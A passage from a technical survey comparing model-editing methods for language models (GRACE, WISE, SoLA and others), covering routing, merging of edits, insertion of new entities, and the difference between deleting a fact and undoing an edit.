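Here q is the query and q′ is a weighted average of the keys, also scaled to length 1. The weights rise steeply with each key's similarity to q. Suppose a rewording has a cosine similarity of 0.78 with the right key and a very low similarity with every other key. The step raises the first similarity to about 0.82, which passes a threshold of 0.80. Fang and colleagues argue that an unrelated prompt resembles many keys about equally, so the step barely moves it towards any one of them. With the step, generalization rose to 93% and specificity stayed at 99%.

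They use only one small step because they prove that, with the standard version of the update, repeated steps would eventually draw every query, including those about unedited facts, into the region spanned by the stored keys.

### WISE: a second copy of one matrix

WISE copies the second weight matrix of one MLP block and edits only the copy. In LLaMA-2, Wang and colleagues used layer 27 of 32, which they chose without tracing facts. In a comparison of layers, the later middle ones worked best, while the first two and the last worked badly.

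Let W be the original matrix, W′ the copy, and k the vector that enters them. WISE computes a routing score,

Δ(k) = ‖W′k − Wk‖

and uses the copy if the score is above a threshold. The score is simply how far apart the two outputs are. In the made-up layer with W = (1, 1), suppose that training has changed the copy to (1, 3). For the key (1, 1), the original returns 2 and the copy returns 4, so the score is 2. For the key (1, 0), both return 1, the score is 0, and it doesn't matter which matrix the layer uses.

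The threshold is the lowest score among all the edits so far. A single edit with a weak effect on the layer therefore lowers the threshold for every prompt.

The copy learns the new answers through ordinary fine-tuning. The loss also has terms for routing:

max(0, Δ(k_u) − 5) + max(0, 20 − Δ(k_e)) + max(0, 10 − Δ(k_e) + Δ(k_u))

where k_e comes from an edited prompt and k_u from an unrelated one. The terms push the scores of edited prompts above 20 and those of unrelated prompts below 5. When Wang and colleagues removed them, specificity after 1,000 edits fell from 100% to 72%. So WISE needs examples of unrelated text, but not an old answer.

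Many edits to one matrix can overwrite each other. To limit this, WISE divides the edits into groups, two by default, and trains a separate copy for each. In each copy it allows only a random 20% of the numbers to change, so two copies have about 4% of their changeable numbers in common as a share of the whole matrix. It then merges the copies in three steps:

1. It drops the least important changes in each copy.
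2. Where the copies disagree about whether a number should go up or down, it picks one direction.
3. It averages the changes that go in that direction and adds the result to the original matrix.

A variant keeps several side copies and uses the one with the highest routing score. After 3,000 edits, it chose the right copy only about 60% of the time. Wang and colleagues suspect that similar edits activated several copies at once. Including earlier edits in training as examples to ignore raised this to nearly 88%.

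WISE generalizes far better than GRACE, but it loses more of its edits as they accumulate. Most later editing methods are designed to fix this. Like WISE, *REPAIR* (2025) trains masked copies of the matrix with a routing loss. *MEMOIR* (2025) adds the output of a separate memory matrix to the original layer's output, and writes each edit to its own subset of the memory's columns.

### Adding a new name

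GRACE avoids the conflict that ROME and MEMIT have when a new entity needs several facts. Its key comes from the end of the prompt, so questions about the Harrow Spire's city and architect have different keys. WISE doesn't compute a single value for the name either. Both editors also accept any prompt and any continuation, so a description doesn't have to fit the form of subject, relation and object.

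However, GRACE stores an answer to a question rather than information about the tower. If someone asks which state the Harrow Spire is in, the question probably won't match the entry for its city, and the base model has no information about the tower. Hartvigsen and colleagues acknowledge this limitation, giving the example of an edit that updates the latest US pandemic from swine flu to COVID but leaves the model's answer about the second-to-last pandemic unchanged.

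Wang and colleagues came closest to testing new entities in an experiment with Temporal, a dataset about subjects that emerged after 2019. Each edit taught GPT-J a paragraph that GPT-4 had written about a subject. The researchers then measured how often the model assigned a sufficiently high probability to the Wikipedia text about the same subject. The table shows the results after 75 edits.

| Editor | Text used for the edit (%) | Wikipedia text (%) | Specificity (%) |
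|---|---:|---:|---:|
| None | 56 | 21 | – |
| ROME | 5 | 0 | 3 |
| MEMIT, all edits at once | 78 | 27 | 97 |
| GRACE | 97 | 28 | 100 |
| WISE | 96 | 37 | 100 |

GRACE and WISE both learned the text well, but much less of it carried over to the Wikipedia passages. WISE gained 16 points over the unedited model and GRACE gained 7. ROME's collapse is weak evidence about new entities, because ROME also collapses after many edits to old ones.

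It's also unclear how new the subjects are. The example Wang and colleagues give is about self-driving cars, which GPT-J's training text surely covered. The experiment also has no matching set of modifications, so it can't show whether insertion is harder than modification.

A single case in Luo, Ran and colleagues (2026), *Reversible Lifelong Model Editing via Semantic Routing-Based LoRA*, looks more like a clean insertion, because the model had no sensible answer to overwrite. Their editor, SoLA, trains a small LoRA module for each edit and activates it when a prompt's last-token vector is very close to the stored key. Before editing, a T5 model answered "Positioning" when asked what position Charles-Joseph Coursol held. After editing, it answered "Mayor of Montreal".

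WISE has some trouble with obscure subjects. Wang and colleagues list failures such as a wrong year for the Swiss Panzer 58 tank and "Dutchian" instead of "Persian" as the language of the magazine Garowe Principles. They attribute these errors to the difficulty of storing facts about rare entities. But the same list gives "American English" as the correct answer to another question about the magazine's language, so the edits may simply have contradicted each other. They also don't report how often WISE failed on common subjects.

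### Could an unfamiliar name confuse the routing?

The prompt "The Harrow Spire is in the city of" shares most of its words with the same prompt about a second new tower. If the model represents each name only weakly, the two prompts' vectors at "of" could be almost identical. GRACE would then answer "Seattle" for both towers, and WISE could make the same mistake because both prompts would get a high routing score.

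None of the experiments above tests this by comparing unfamiliar names with familiar ones. Rizwan and colleagues' results with swapped names show that even familiar names can be hard to tell apart when the rest of the prompt is the same.

Fang and colleagues tested a related problem with WikiBigEdit, where the questions that should stay unaffected share subjects and relations with the edits. HoReN's edit success was still about 99% there, but its specificity was 63–68%, compared with 99% on zsRE. They attribute the drop partly to longer and less regular prompts. The result still suggests that after a user inserts a new tower's city, other questions about the tower may get wrong answers.

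Training may remove the confusion. Rizwan and colleagues built PENME, an editor with a small network that moves rewordings closer together and pushes apart prompts with misleading shared words. After 2,000 CounterFact edits to Llama-2-7B, PENME scored 90.6% on rewordings and 86.9% on specificity, while GRACE scored 0.2% and 99.7%. When they trained the network on one set of edits and used it for another, PENME still scored 81.8% on rewordings. So the network doesn't need training on each edit, though Llama-2's training data probably covered most of the subjects in both sets.

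### Deleting a fact and deleting an edit

As with SERAC, a user can delete the Space Needle's city only by storing a refusal, so everything depends on whether a prompt matches the edit. A missed match matters much more for deletion than for insertion:

| Operation | The prompt matches the edit | The prompt misses, or the user has removed the edit |
|---|---|---|
| Insertion | The new fact | A guess or "I don't know" |
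| Modification | The new answer | The old answer |
| Deletion | A refusal | The fact that the user wanted to hide |

GRACE's weakness on rewordings is therefore a serious fault in a deletion tool, and it probably explains why GRACE hid so little in Li and colleagues' unlearning tests. Someone with access to the weights doesn't even need a rewording, because they can switch off the codebook or the side copy and query the original model.

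Removing an edit is different from removing a fact, as Luo and colleagues show with SoLA. Their T5 model originally dated the Tsetserleg earthquake to 20 February 1905. An edit corrected this to 9 July, and when they deleted the edit's key, the model went back to the February date. Another edit, which they had left in place, still worked. They describe SoLA as the first reversible editor, but Hartvigsen and colleagues had already pointed out that users can easily undo GRACE edits.

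As with ROME, removing an edit deletes a fact if the model got the fact only from that edit. Removing an edit is easier with GRACE than with ROME because later edits haven't changed the original weights.

Even so, undoing a single GRACE edit can affect others. In the T5 experiment, each entry covered about seven edits on average, so removing one entry could undo all of them. And if adding the entry split an older one, the older entry keeps its smaller radius unless the user restores it. SoLA avoids both problems by keeping a separate, frozen module for each edit. WISE is less flexible because merging mixes many edits in the same matrix. A user can discard the whole side copy and return to the original model, but can't easily remove one fact and keep the rest.
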